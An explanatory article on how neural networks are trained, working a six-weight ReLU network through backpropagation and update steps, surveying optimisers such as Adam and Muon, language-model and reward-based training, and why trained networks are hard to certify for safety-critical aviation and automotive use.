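# How neural networks learn by adjusting weights, and why the resulting behaviour is hard to certify

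## Weights, errors and certification: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. Engineers supply examples of the output they want, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's output comes close. Neural networks recognise images, translate text and run chatbots, and manufacturers of aircraft and cars want to put them into equipment whose failure could kill people. The authorities that approve such equipment have worked for decades with software in which a person wrote every instruction and can say which requirement it serves. Most of the difficulty in certifying a trained network arises because nobody can say which requirement each of its numbers serves.

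The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A weight, also called a parameter, is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. A weight near zero makes the influence negligible, and a negative weight means a rise in one unit's output lowers the other's sum. Most networks also add a number called the bias to each unit's sum, and training adjusts it along with the weights.

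Engineers arrange units in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the result, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a neural network similarly in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, as a graph of connected nodes, organised in layers, with weights on the connections.

The fixed function inside a hidden unit is often ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The network needs a function whose graph is not a straight line, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without such a function, a network of fifty layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. With ReLU, a unit outputs zero for some inputs and contributes for others, so the network follows different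 straight-line rules in different regions of its input.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. A common choice, for an output y and a desired value t, is ½(y − t)², which is zero only when the two agree. Training tries to make the loss small on the training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input with the output the developers want for it. A low loss on those examples could mean that the network has merely fitted them, so developers also keep a held-out test set, which they use only to measure performance. They usually set aside further examples, the validation set, for choosing such things as the number of layers. After training, they stop changing the weights, which are then called frozen. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval.

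A frozen network is a fixed function, and anyone who has the file can read every weight, so neither randomness nor secrecy is the main obstacle to certifying it.

### A network with six weights

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + 0.5·h2

Two weights of 0.5 lead into h1, weights of 1 and −1 lead into h2, and weights of 1 and 0.5 lead from the hidden units to the output. The network has no biases. It is meant to output 2·x1, whatever x2 is.

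For the input (1, 0.5), h1 is 0.75 and h2 is 0.5, so y = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, but the rule gives 2. For (0, 1), h1 is 0.5 and h2 is ReLU(−1) = 0, so y = 0.5, but the rule gives 0. The losses on these two examples are 0.5 and 0.125.

When neither input is negative, the network's output depends on which input is larger. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the two x2 terms cancel and the output is x1, half of what it should be. If x2 is larger, h2 contributes nothing and the output is the average of the two inputs. That average equals twice the first input whenever x2 is three times x1. For example, the input (0.2, 0.6) gives 0.4, which is correct. The network would have a loss of zero on a test set made up only of such inputs.

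The problem lies in the network's weights, not its layout. With h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(−x1) and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2, the same two hidden units follow the intended rule exactly for every input, including negative ones. A network has a weight error when its weights differ from every setting that gives the intended behaviour. Such an error can arise in two ways. A learned weight error is one that training left behind, perhaps because the examples were too few or misleading, or because the procedure stopped at a poor setting. A stored weight error occurs when rounding or a hardware fault changes the weights that training produced.

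If a memory fault flips the sign of the −1 in the example network, h2 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2). The output for (0, 1) rises from 0.5 to 1, further from the 0 that the rule gives. The output for (1, 0.5) rises from 1 to 1.5, closer to the rule's value of 2. A memory fault can therefore partly offset a learned error on some inputs and add to it on others.

Road-vehicle standards draw a similar line. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) contrasts ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning components, with ISO/PAS 21448, which covers unexpected behaviour when no component has a fault in the traditional sense. A flipped sign is a malfunction, whereas a learned weight error belongs in the second category because the network works as its developers trained it but not as they intended. Tambon and colleagues found that ISO/PAS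 21448 gave this possibility serious consideration but set no strict criteria for the problems peculiar to machine learning.

### Different weights, same function

Although the definition refers to weights that depart from a good setting, an inspector cannot find the error by checking the weights one at a time, because no single weight has a correct value to compare it with.

Swapping the example network's two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the number in all six weight positions but not the function, because the output adds the same two terms in the other order. Doubling both weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it also leaves the function unchanged. For the input (1, 0.5), h1 rises from 0.75 to 1.5, but the halved outgoing weight keeps its contribution to the output the same. This works for every input because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any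 positive c.

| Setting | x1 to h1 | x2 to h1 | x1 to h2 | x2 to h2 | h1 to y | h2 to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hidden units swapped | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h1 rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intended rule | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The top three rows describe the same faulty function. The weight from x1 to h1 is 0.5 in the original network and 1 in the rescaled version, which behaves identically. The weight is also 1 in the bottom row, where the network is right, so knowing that it is 1 does not show whether the network is faulty.

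Ten hidden units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each unit's scale can take any positive value. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "scale orbit" for the set of all settings that rescaling can reach from a given one, all of which represent exactly the same function. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that swapping and positive rescaling, alone or combined, are the only transformations in a broad class of smooth ones that leave the function unchanged at every setting of the weights. They also showed that each hidden unit's free scale removes one degree of freedom, so the example network's six numbers provide at most four degrees of freedom.

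If the number of units may vary, there are still more ways to build networks that differ inside but produce the same output. One can duplicate a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit with outgoing weights of zero and any incoming weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses both constructions. Reordering units also works with functions other than ReLU, as long as all the units in a layer share the same one. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe a larger freedom in transformers, the design behind large language models. One can multiply one block of weights by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in another block.

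An inspector could try to remove this freedom by listing the units in a fixed order and scaling each to a standard size, but there would still be several correct settings to compare with. For example, if the inputs are never negative, the network h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x2) and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2 also gives exactly twice the first input, and no swap or rescaling turns its weights into the ones in the bottom row of the table.

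It is equally hard to tell which weight caused a single wrong answer. Raising only the x1-to-h1 weight, from 0.5 to 1.5, would change the output for the input (1, 0.5) to the correct value of 2, but so would raising only the h2-to-y weight, from 0.5 to 2.5.

Stored errors are easier to detect in one respect, because comparing the weights with a saved copy of the trained weights reveals whether a number has changed. The comparison does not reveal whether the change matters for the output, and the saved copy may itself contain a learned error. Both kinds of error therefore appear in the network's behaviour, on inputs where the output differs from the intended one, and nobody can identify them by looking at a single weight.

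### What certification asks for

Certification is a formal judgement, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Tambon and colleagues quote a definition in which an outside body confirms in writing that what it has examined meets the specified requirements. The judgement needs a specification, an operating domain and evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) requires nearly the same of any claim that an AI system is reliable, which must come with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence.

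A specification is a precise statement of what the network must do or must never do, such as "Twice the first input, to within 0.1". Real tasks can seldom be specified so precisely. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that detects runways in camera images. No text or model can list every way a runway may look in all weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers collect millions of images, hoping the data will complete the requirement. Part of the specification then exists only as examples, and an error in the examples becomes an error in what the network is supposed to do.

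The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which people may use the system. For the example network, it might be "both inputs between 0 and 1". EASA's concept paper calls for the distribution of each operating parameter in addition to its range, and for any dependence between parameters, such as a limit on one that varies with the value of another.

Evidence is whatever supports the claim that the network meets its specification within its domain. Developers of safety-critical systems commonly present it in an assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a stated claim is true. The value of a piece of evidence depends on the claim, and people who call a network "safe" or "verified" may mean any of three claims.

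One possible claim is that the network is correct for every input in a stated set. For the example network, the claim could be that the output is within 0.1 of 2·x1 for all inputs between 0 and 1. A single counterexample, such as the input (1, 0.5), refutes this. When the set is too large to test in full, only a mathematical proof can establish the claim. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) says that a proof "discharges" an obligation, whereas test data, engineering judgement and an authorised person's decision can only satisfy it "with stated evidence". A proof applies only to the stated set, the stated specification and the given weights, so it gives no information about inputs outside the set.

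A different claim is that the failure rate lies below a limit, with a stated confidence. The claim needs a confidence level because testers infer the rate from a sample of inputs. It also needs an account of where the inputs come from. With the same weights and specification, the example network's output misses the tolerance of 0.1 about 87% of the time if its inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but never if the second input is always three times the first. Engineers therefore define reliability as the probability of operating without failure under specified conditions for a specified period. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) declines to apply the classical formula to AI agents because it would assume a fixed distribution of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure. The simplest evidence that a failure rate is below a limit is a pass rate on representative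 tests, but *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) regards this as insufficient without some understanding of what causes the errors and how they are distributed.

The remaining claim is that the developers followed a sound process. EASA's version for trained networks is "learning assurance", the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. This kind of claim bears on behaviour only indirectly. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain the inference for conventional software, for which the aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at the most critical level. Meeting the objectives gives confidence that faults are rare, and one infers a low probability of failure from that rarity. Littlewood and Strigini treated this inference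 as a theory that needed experimental validation.

The inference has less support when the system is a trained network. Reviewers of conventional aviation software can trace each line of code to a requirement and ask whether the line implements it. Vidot and colleagues point out that learned weights can't be traced to requirements in this way. A reviewer who finds a weight of 0.5 on the connection from x1 to h1 has no requirement to check it against, and rescaling could have made it 1 without changing the network's behaviour. Reviewers have to examine the data and the training procedure instead. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and how they verified that the resulting model performs its intended function.

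## How the error in the output changes each weight

Reviewers who cannot trace a weight to a requirement have to examine the procedure that produced it. Most of that procedure is one operation repeated many times. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One such change of all the weights is called an update step.

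### The gradient and the chain rule

The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes and all the others stay the same. The entry for a weight w is written ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss. If the entry is −1, raising the weight by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.001. If the entry is zero, a small change in the weight makes almost no difference to the loss.

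A weight inside a network affects the loss only through a series of intermediate quantities. The chain rule of calculus gives the overall rate as the product of the rates along the way. In the example network, take the weight from x1 to h1 when the input is (1, 0.5) and the desired output is 2. The network outputs 1. Raising the weight by 0.001 raises the sum entering h1 by 0.001 times x1, which is 0.001. That sum is positive, so ReLU passes on the whole increase. The weight from h1 to the output is 1, so y also rises by 0.001. The loss ½(y − 2)² changes at the rate y − 2, which is −1, so the loss falls by about 0.001. As a product:

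∂L/∂w = (y − 2) × (weight from h1 to y) × (slope of ReLU) × x1 = −1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = −1

The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. (The slope is undefined at exactly zero, where software usually sets it to 0.) With the input (0, 1), the sum entering h2 is −1, so the slope is 0 and the product for each weight into h2 is also 0. That example doesn't change those two weights, however wrong the output is.

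Two rules cover every weight in a layered network. Both use a unit's error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with the sum entering that unit:

gradient of a weight = error signal of the receiving unit × output of the sending unit

error signal of a hidden unit = slope of its function × total of (outgoing weight × error signal of the unit it leads to)

The sum in the lower rule includes every unit that the hidden unit feeds, because a change in the hidden unit's output affects the loss through each of them. With the squared loss, the error signal at the output unit is y − t, the output minus the desired value.

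The rule for hidden units solves a problem that had held up the field, which is that a training example gives a target value for y but not for h1 or h2. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explains that the procedure has to decide when the hidden units should be active, which amounts to deciding what they represent. The error signal makes a target for h1 unnecessary because it gives the direction in which h1 should move and how strongly the loss depends on it.

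Backpropagation applies these rules in an order that avoids repeated work. Together with the update, the procedure has four steps:

1. Forward pass: compute each unit's sum and output, layer by layer from the input, and store them.
2. Output error: compare the output with the desired value and compute the error signal at the output unit.
3. Backward pass: go through the layers from last to first. In each layer, compute the gradients of the incoming weights, then the error signals of the layer before.
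4. Update: subtract from each weight its gradient times the learning rate.

Strictly speaking, backpropagation ends when the whole gradient is known, and the update is a separate rule that engineers can exchange for another. In its simplest form, called gradient descent, the update is

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where the arrow means "becomes" and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that engineers choose. The minus sign moves each weight against its gradient, so a weight with a negative gradient rises.

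### One update step by hand

For the input (1, 0.5), the forward pass gives h1 = 0.75, h2 = 0.5 and y = 1. The desired output is 2, so the loss is 0.5 and the error signal at the output is −1. Multiplying it by 0.75 and 0.5 gives the gradients of the two weights out of the hidden units. The error signal of h1 is −1 times its outgoing weight of 1, which is −1. The error signal of h2 is −1 times 0.5, which is −0.5. Multiplying each of these by the inputs 1 and 0.5 gives the remaining four gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1, the whole step is:

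| Weight | Before | Gradient | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to y | 1 | −0.75 | +0.075 | 1.075 |
| h2 to y | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| x1 to h1 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| x2 to h1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| x2 to h2 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.025 | −0.975 |

A new forward pass with these weights gives h1 = 0.875 and h2 = 0.5625, so y = 1.075 × 0.875 + 0.55 × 0.5625 = 1.25. The output has risen from 1 to 1.25, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.281.

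Multiplying each weight change by its gradient and adding the results gives a predicted fall in loss of 0.2375, slightly more than the actual fall of 0.219. The gradients change as the weights move, so the prediction gets less accurate as the step gets longer. With a learning rate of 1, the same six gradients would take the output from 1 to 4.625, far past the target, and the loss would rise from 0.5 to about 3.45. With a learning rate of 0.01, the output would reach only 1.024. Engineers therefore have to find a learning rate that is large enough to make progress but small enough for the prediction to remain reasonably accurate.

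A large gradient does not mean that a weight is faulty. The step moves three of the six weights towards the setting in the background section's table that follows the intended rule exactly, and the other three away from it. For instance, it raises the x2-to-h1 weight from 0.5 to 0.55, although a network that ignores x2 could have 0 there. The output for this example was too low and x2 is positive, so giving x2 more influence reduces the loss. A single example cannot show that x2 should have no influence, and the step makes the output for (0, 1) worse.

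The step also depends on the particular weights, not just the function they compute. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves every output the same, as shown in the background section, but changes the gradients. The gradient for the weight out of h1 becomes −1.5 instead of −0.75, and the gradients for the weights into h1 become −0.5 and −0.25 instead of −1 and −0.5. Before the step, no test of their outputs could tell the two networks apart. After one step with the same example and learning rate, the rescaled network outputs 1.325 and the original outputs 1.25.

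### Why one backward pass is enough

A more obvious way to estimate the gradient is to change each weight slightly in turn and rerun the network. Raising the x1-to-h1 weight by 0.001, for example, lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4990005, which gives a rate of −0.9995, close to the true −1. This method takes one run with the original weights and one more for each weight, so the example network, which has six weights, would need seven runs.

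The trials repeat calculations unnecessarily. Every weight in the example affects the loss through y, so each trial recomputes how y affects the loss. Backpropagation computes that rate once and reuses it for all six weights. Likewise, it computes the error signal of h1 once and uses it for both weights into h1. This avoids more repetition in larger layers. If 1,000 units feed another 1,000, there are a million weights between them but only 1,000 error signals on the receiving side. Once those are known, each weight needs one multiplication to get its gradient and one more to pass the error signal back, compared with one in the forward pass.

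This is a general property of calculations that end in a single number. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls it the cheap gradient principle, meaning that computing a gradient takes a small multiple of the work of computing the function itself, however many variables there are. For calculations made only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, he gives the ratio as exactly three if one counts multiplications. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods by which programs compute derivatives, puts the typical ratio at two to three and says it is guaranteed to be below six. It also reports timings for a formula from physics. Finding the gradient by trials took about 7 times as long as evaluating the formula with 8 variables, and almost 29 times as long with 50. The backward method took about twice as long as evaluating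 the formula in both cases.

The principle holds because training combines the errors in all the outputs into a single number, the loss. The computation needed to find how fast each output changes with each weight would grow with the number of outputs, and Griewank shows that no method can avoid this in general.

The backward pass saves time but uses more memory. It needs the outputs of all the units, in the reverse of the order the forward pass produced them, so the computer has to store them or compute them again. Large training runs do some of each. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six openly released language models. When training the largest, which has about 379 billion weights, the developers discarded some intermediate values in each layer and recomputed them during the backward pass. Finding this model's gradient by trials would have taken about 379 billion extra runs for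 each update step, and its main training phase had 450,000 steps.

### Batches and momentum

Engineers want the weights to suit the whole training set, so the gradient they would ideally follow is the average over all its examples. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradients over every example before each change of the weights. This is impractical when there are trillions of examples. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random sample, called a batch or mini-batch, for each step. For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B, the rule is

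g = (g₁ + … + g_B) / B

w ← w − η × g

When a batch contains the two examples from the background section, (1, 0.5) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 0, the step uses the average of their gradients. For the x2-to-h1 weight, the gradient is −0.5 on the first example, because the output is too low, and +0.5 on the second, because the output is too high. These average to zero, so that weight stays at 0.5. The other five weights rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss falls from 0.3125 to about 0.269, although the loss on (0, 1) rises slightly.

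A batch gives only an estimate of the full average, and a larger batch gives a less noisy one. If the examples are independent, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/B for a batch of B examples. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, derives a rule of thumb from this. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch grows keeps the random part of each step the same size, so a batch four times as big allows a learning rate twice as high.

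Engineers also find these numbers by experiment. The developers of K2-Horizon trained small models at a range of settings and found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of weights. They used a peak rate of 0.0008 for their smallest model and 0.00014 for the largest. In another trial, halving the batch lowered the final training loss of three small models by 2.7% to 5.1%. The gain on validation examples was at most 1.1%, and one model did slightly worse. They nevertheless halved the planned batch for the largest model, to 33.6 million tokens (words and word fragments).

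Two further precautions limit the damage from a bad step. The developers started training with a learning rate of one ten-thousandth of the peak and raised it over several thousand steps. They also clipped the gradient, shrinking it to a length of 1 whenever it was longer than that. The length is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. The gradient in the worked example has a length of about 1.54, so clipping would multiply each of the six changes by about 0.65.

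Successive batches pull the weights in somewhat different directions, and momentum smooths this out. Rumelhart and colleagues already used it in 1986. Each change includes a fraction α of the previous one:

change ← −η × g + α × previous change

In the worked example, the first step raises the x1-to-h1 weight by 0.1. If the next step uses the same example, the gradient is about −0.81 and plain gradient descent raises the weight by another 0.081. With α = 0.9, momentum adds 0.09, so the weight rises by 0.171 instead. The steps get longer if the gradients keep the same sign, and gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel.

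### Adam

Gradients can differ in size by large factors from one weight to another, so a single learning rate may be too high for some weights and too low for others. Adam, which most developers of language models have used in some form, adjusts the step for each weight separately. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g

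v ← β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The settings β1 and β2 determine how quickly the influence of old gradients fades, and for K2-Horizon they were 0.9 and 0.95. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam scales them up during the early steps.

After that correction, m equals the gradient at the first step and √v equals its size, so their ratio is either 1 or −1. Adam's first step therefore moves every weight by the full learning rate. In the worked example, Adam raises all six weights by 0.1, even though the gradient of the x1-to-h1 weight is four times that of the x2-to-h2 weight. The output goes from 1 to 1.38. In later steps, a weight whose gradient keeps its sign continues to move by about the learning rate each time. A weight whose gradient changes sign from batch to batch moves much less,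 because m is close to zero while √v is not.

Developers mostly use a variant called AdamW, which also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is another small number. This is called weight decay, and it shrinks weights towards zero unless the gradients counteract it. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues similarly shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the shrinkage at the peak learning rate is only about one part in 100,000 per step, but over 450,000 steps a weight that never received a gradient would still shrink to about 1% of its original size.

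At the peak learning rate of 0.00014, a typical change to a weight near 1 would be lost to rounding in the 16-bit format that the developers used for the forward and backward passes, so they kept a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format and applied the updates to that.

### Muon and the choice of method for large models

Adam treats the weights as a long list and ignores which units they connect. Muon, a method from 2024, instead works on the whole table of weights between two layers, which mathematicians call a matrix. If G is the matrix of gradients and M a running total of past gradients, the core of the version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is

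M ← μ × M + G

O = orthogonalise(μ × M + G)

W ← (1 − ηλ) × W − η × c × O

Here W is the matrix of weights, μ has the same role as α in momentum, and c is a scaling factor that depends on the size of the matrix.

Orthogonalising a matrix evens out its strengths in different directions. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In a gradient matrix, one or two patterns often have much larger singular values than the rest and so dominate the step. Muon keeps the patterns but sets their strengths to about 1. If the matrix is written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ.

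In the batch of two examples, the average gradients of the weights into h1 are −0.5 and 0, and those of the weights into h2 are −0.25 and −0.125. The singular values of this matrix are about 0.56 and 0.11, so one pattern is about five times as strong as the other. After orthogonalisation, the entries are about −0.93 and 0.37 for h1, and −0.37 and −0.93 for h2. With η = 0.1, c = 1 and no weight decay, Muon lowers the x2-to-h1 weight from 0.5 to 0.463, even though its average gradient is zero. Plain gradient descent and Adam would leave it unchanged at this step.

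Finding U and V exactly would take too long for large matrices, so Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplication. Each round replaces every singular value s by a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, where a, b and c are fixed numbers (this c is unrelated to the scaling factor). DeepSeek-V4's developers used ten rounds. In the first eight, a is about 3.44, so small singular values more than triple each time until they come close to 1. In the last two, a, b and c are 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so a singular value that has reached 1 stays there.

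Muon applies only to weights that form a matrix. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey of training methods, notes that developers typically don't use it for the input and output layers. They usually train the remaining weights with AdamW, as DeepSeek did, so a single model may be trained with two different update rules.

According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, and Khona and colleagues still describe Adam-style methods as the most common. Developers have trained several recent large models with Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-weight model, unrelated to K2-Horizon, that its developers trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified Muon. Muon was also the main method for DeepSeek-V4 and for the model described in *Motif 3* (2026). The developers of K2-Horizon, however, trained all six of their models with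 AdamW.

Direct comparisons favour Muon. *MONA* (2026), which proposes a further refinement, cites a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Khona and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP on models with up to 72 billion weights, adjusting the learning rates to make the steps similar in size. Muon and SOAP did consistently better than AdamW. The difference mattered most with very large batches, where AdamW's performance deteriorated but that of the other two did not, even at 100 million tokens per step.

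Reports on individual models are weaker evidence. The Kimi K2 developers saw no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in loss that can disrupt a long run. The developers of K2-Horizon counted 376 spike episodes during the main training of their largest model, and 40 times they returned to a point more than 250 steps earlier in training. More than half of the episodes occurred on stretches of training that they later discarded. But the two models differ in design and data as well as in update rule, and the K2-Horizon developers say their spikes persisted because the learning rate stayed at its peak for most of the run.

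Muon also needed an extra safeguard in Kimi K2, because it can make the scores that determine how much one token influences another grow out of control. The developers added a rule called QK-Clip, which shrinks the relevant weights when this happens. In preliminary experiments for Motif 3, a rule of this kind shrank one shared block of weights faster than training could restore it, until the block approached zero. Some changes to weights are therefore not responses to an error in the output. Another example is the largest K2-Horizon model, whose developers averaged four versions of its weights from the last few thousand steps of the main phase before they trained it further.

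### Predicting the next word

A language model does not output a single number to compare with a target. For each position in a text, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which for most of the K2-Horizon models has about 250,000 entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

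The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p(correct token), where the correct token is the one that comes next in the text. The loss is zero if the model gives that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the text continues with the token that scored 1, the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. The error signal at each score is again the output minus the desired output, where the output is the token's probability and the desired output is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The error signals are therefore 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. The step pushes the correct token's score up and the other two down, with a stronger push on the one the model wrongly preferred than on the other incorrect token. The rest of the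 backward pass is the same as in the six-weight network.

No one has to label the examples, because the targets come from the text itself. The procedure can therefore use almost any text, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts what somebody wrote. If a sentence in the training data contains a factual mistake, the update step makes that mistake more probable, just as it would a correct statement.

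The scale of such training also makes it practically impossible to trace a weight's value to the examples that shaped it. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the main training phase alone could change a weight 450,000 times, and later phases changed it further. Each change in the main phase depended on an average over a batch of 33.6 million tokens and, through Adam's running averages, on earlier batches.

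### Learning from a reward

For some tasks, developers can judge an answer but have no correct answer to give as a target. A program may pass its tests, for example, although nobody has written down how it should look. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output by drawing at random from its own probabilities, and a person or a program gives it a reward R, a number that is higher for better outputs. The simplest method, which Ronald Williams, one of the authors of the 1986 paper, published in 1992, is equivalent to using the loss

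−(R − b) × ln p(chosen output)

where b is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same task. This is the cross-entropy with the network's own choice as the target, multiplied by how much better than usual that choice turned out to be.

If the model happens to choose the token with a probability of 0.245 from the same three tokens, a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0 give error signals of 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, the same as if the text had contained that token. With a reward of 0 and a baseline of 0.5, the signals are −0.333, 0.378 and −0.045, so the step makes the chosen token less likely. The backward pass runs only through the network and does not require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite or a human judge.

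The developers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the largest K2-Horizon model, each in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The developers then merged the five sets of weights into one.

A reward carries much less information than a target, because an answer of thousands of tokens may receive a single number. In the basic method, a high reward makes every token in the answer more likely, including any mistakes that happened not to affect the score. The useful choices stand out only over many attempts. The gradient also follows the reward as the developers defined it, so if a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the training step reinforces that answer, and the training procedure cannot detect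 the resulting error in the weights.

### From the perceptron to backpropagation

The perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, already learned by adjusting weights after errors. Its output unit gave 1 if its weighted sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a wrong answer, the rule changed each weight by

η × (t − y) × input

so a weight rose if the output should have been 1 and fell if it should have been 0. Rosenblatt's rule trained only a single layer. The perceptron had units between input and output that detected features, but people set the connections into them by hand, and Rumelhart and colleagues therefore did not count them as true hidden units.

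In 1960, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used the same formula but set y to the weighted sum before any threshold. The correction then depends on the size of the error, and the rule, known as the Widrow-Hoff rule or delta rule, is gradient descent on the squared loss for one layer. Applied to the output unit of the example network, it changes the h1-to-y weight by 0.1 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.075, the same as in the table above. It cannot adjust the four weights into the hidden units, because it requires a desired value for the unit whose weights it adjusts, and the hidden units have none.

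Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but did not have a working method. His threshold units were an obstacle because the slope of a threshold function is zero everywhere except at the jump, and one zero factor makes the whole product in the chain rule zero.

The efficient backward calculation came from people working on other problems. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described it in his 1970 master's thesis. According to Griewank, he wanted to estimate how rounding errors in the steps of a long calculation affect its result, and the same derivatives give that estimate. He did not promote it as a way to compute gradients, and he did not publish in English until 1976. Griewank also reports that Gerardi Ostrowski had used the idea about five years earlier in models of chemical processes. Paul Werbos connected it with neural networks in the following years,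 and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at a version of it in the mid-1980s.

Rumelhart and colleagues made the method widely known in 1986 by showing what hidden units could learn. In one experiment, a network with six inputs, each on or off, had to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any information about symmetry, so a network without hidden units cannot do the task. The researchers started with small random weights, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical gradients and stay identical. A network with two hidden units learned the task after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns.

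That network was small enough for the researchers to read its weights. For each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern produced a weighted sum of zero. On each side of the centre, the sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns produced a different sum, and only its own mirror image could cancel it. The researchers had not designed this solution. They warned that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights, although in their experience it rarely settled on much worse ones.

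## What training achieves on its examples, and what follows for similar new ones

Rumelhart and colleagues could not guarantee that gradient descent finds the best weights. Mathematicians have since proved a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the learning rate is small enough. Developers routinely use larger rates, and training usually works anyway. Once training ends, they can measure the loss on every training example, but it is harder to say what a low training loss implies for new inputs.

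### The classical guarantee

An update step can overshoot because the gradient changes as the weights move. The curvature of the loss is the rate of this change. For a single weight x with loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, the gradient is Sx, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With S = 10, a learning rate of 0.15 multiplies x by −0.5, and x soon gets close to the best value, zero. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so x flips sign and grows in size at every step. In general, x approaches zero if η is below 2/S and grows in size if η is above it.

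With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction in which they move. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss.) If the curvature is nowhere above S along a step, then

loss after ≤ loss before − η × (1 − ηS/2) × |g|²

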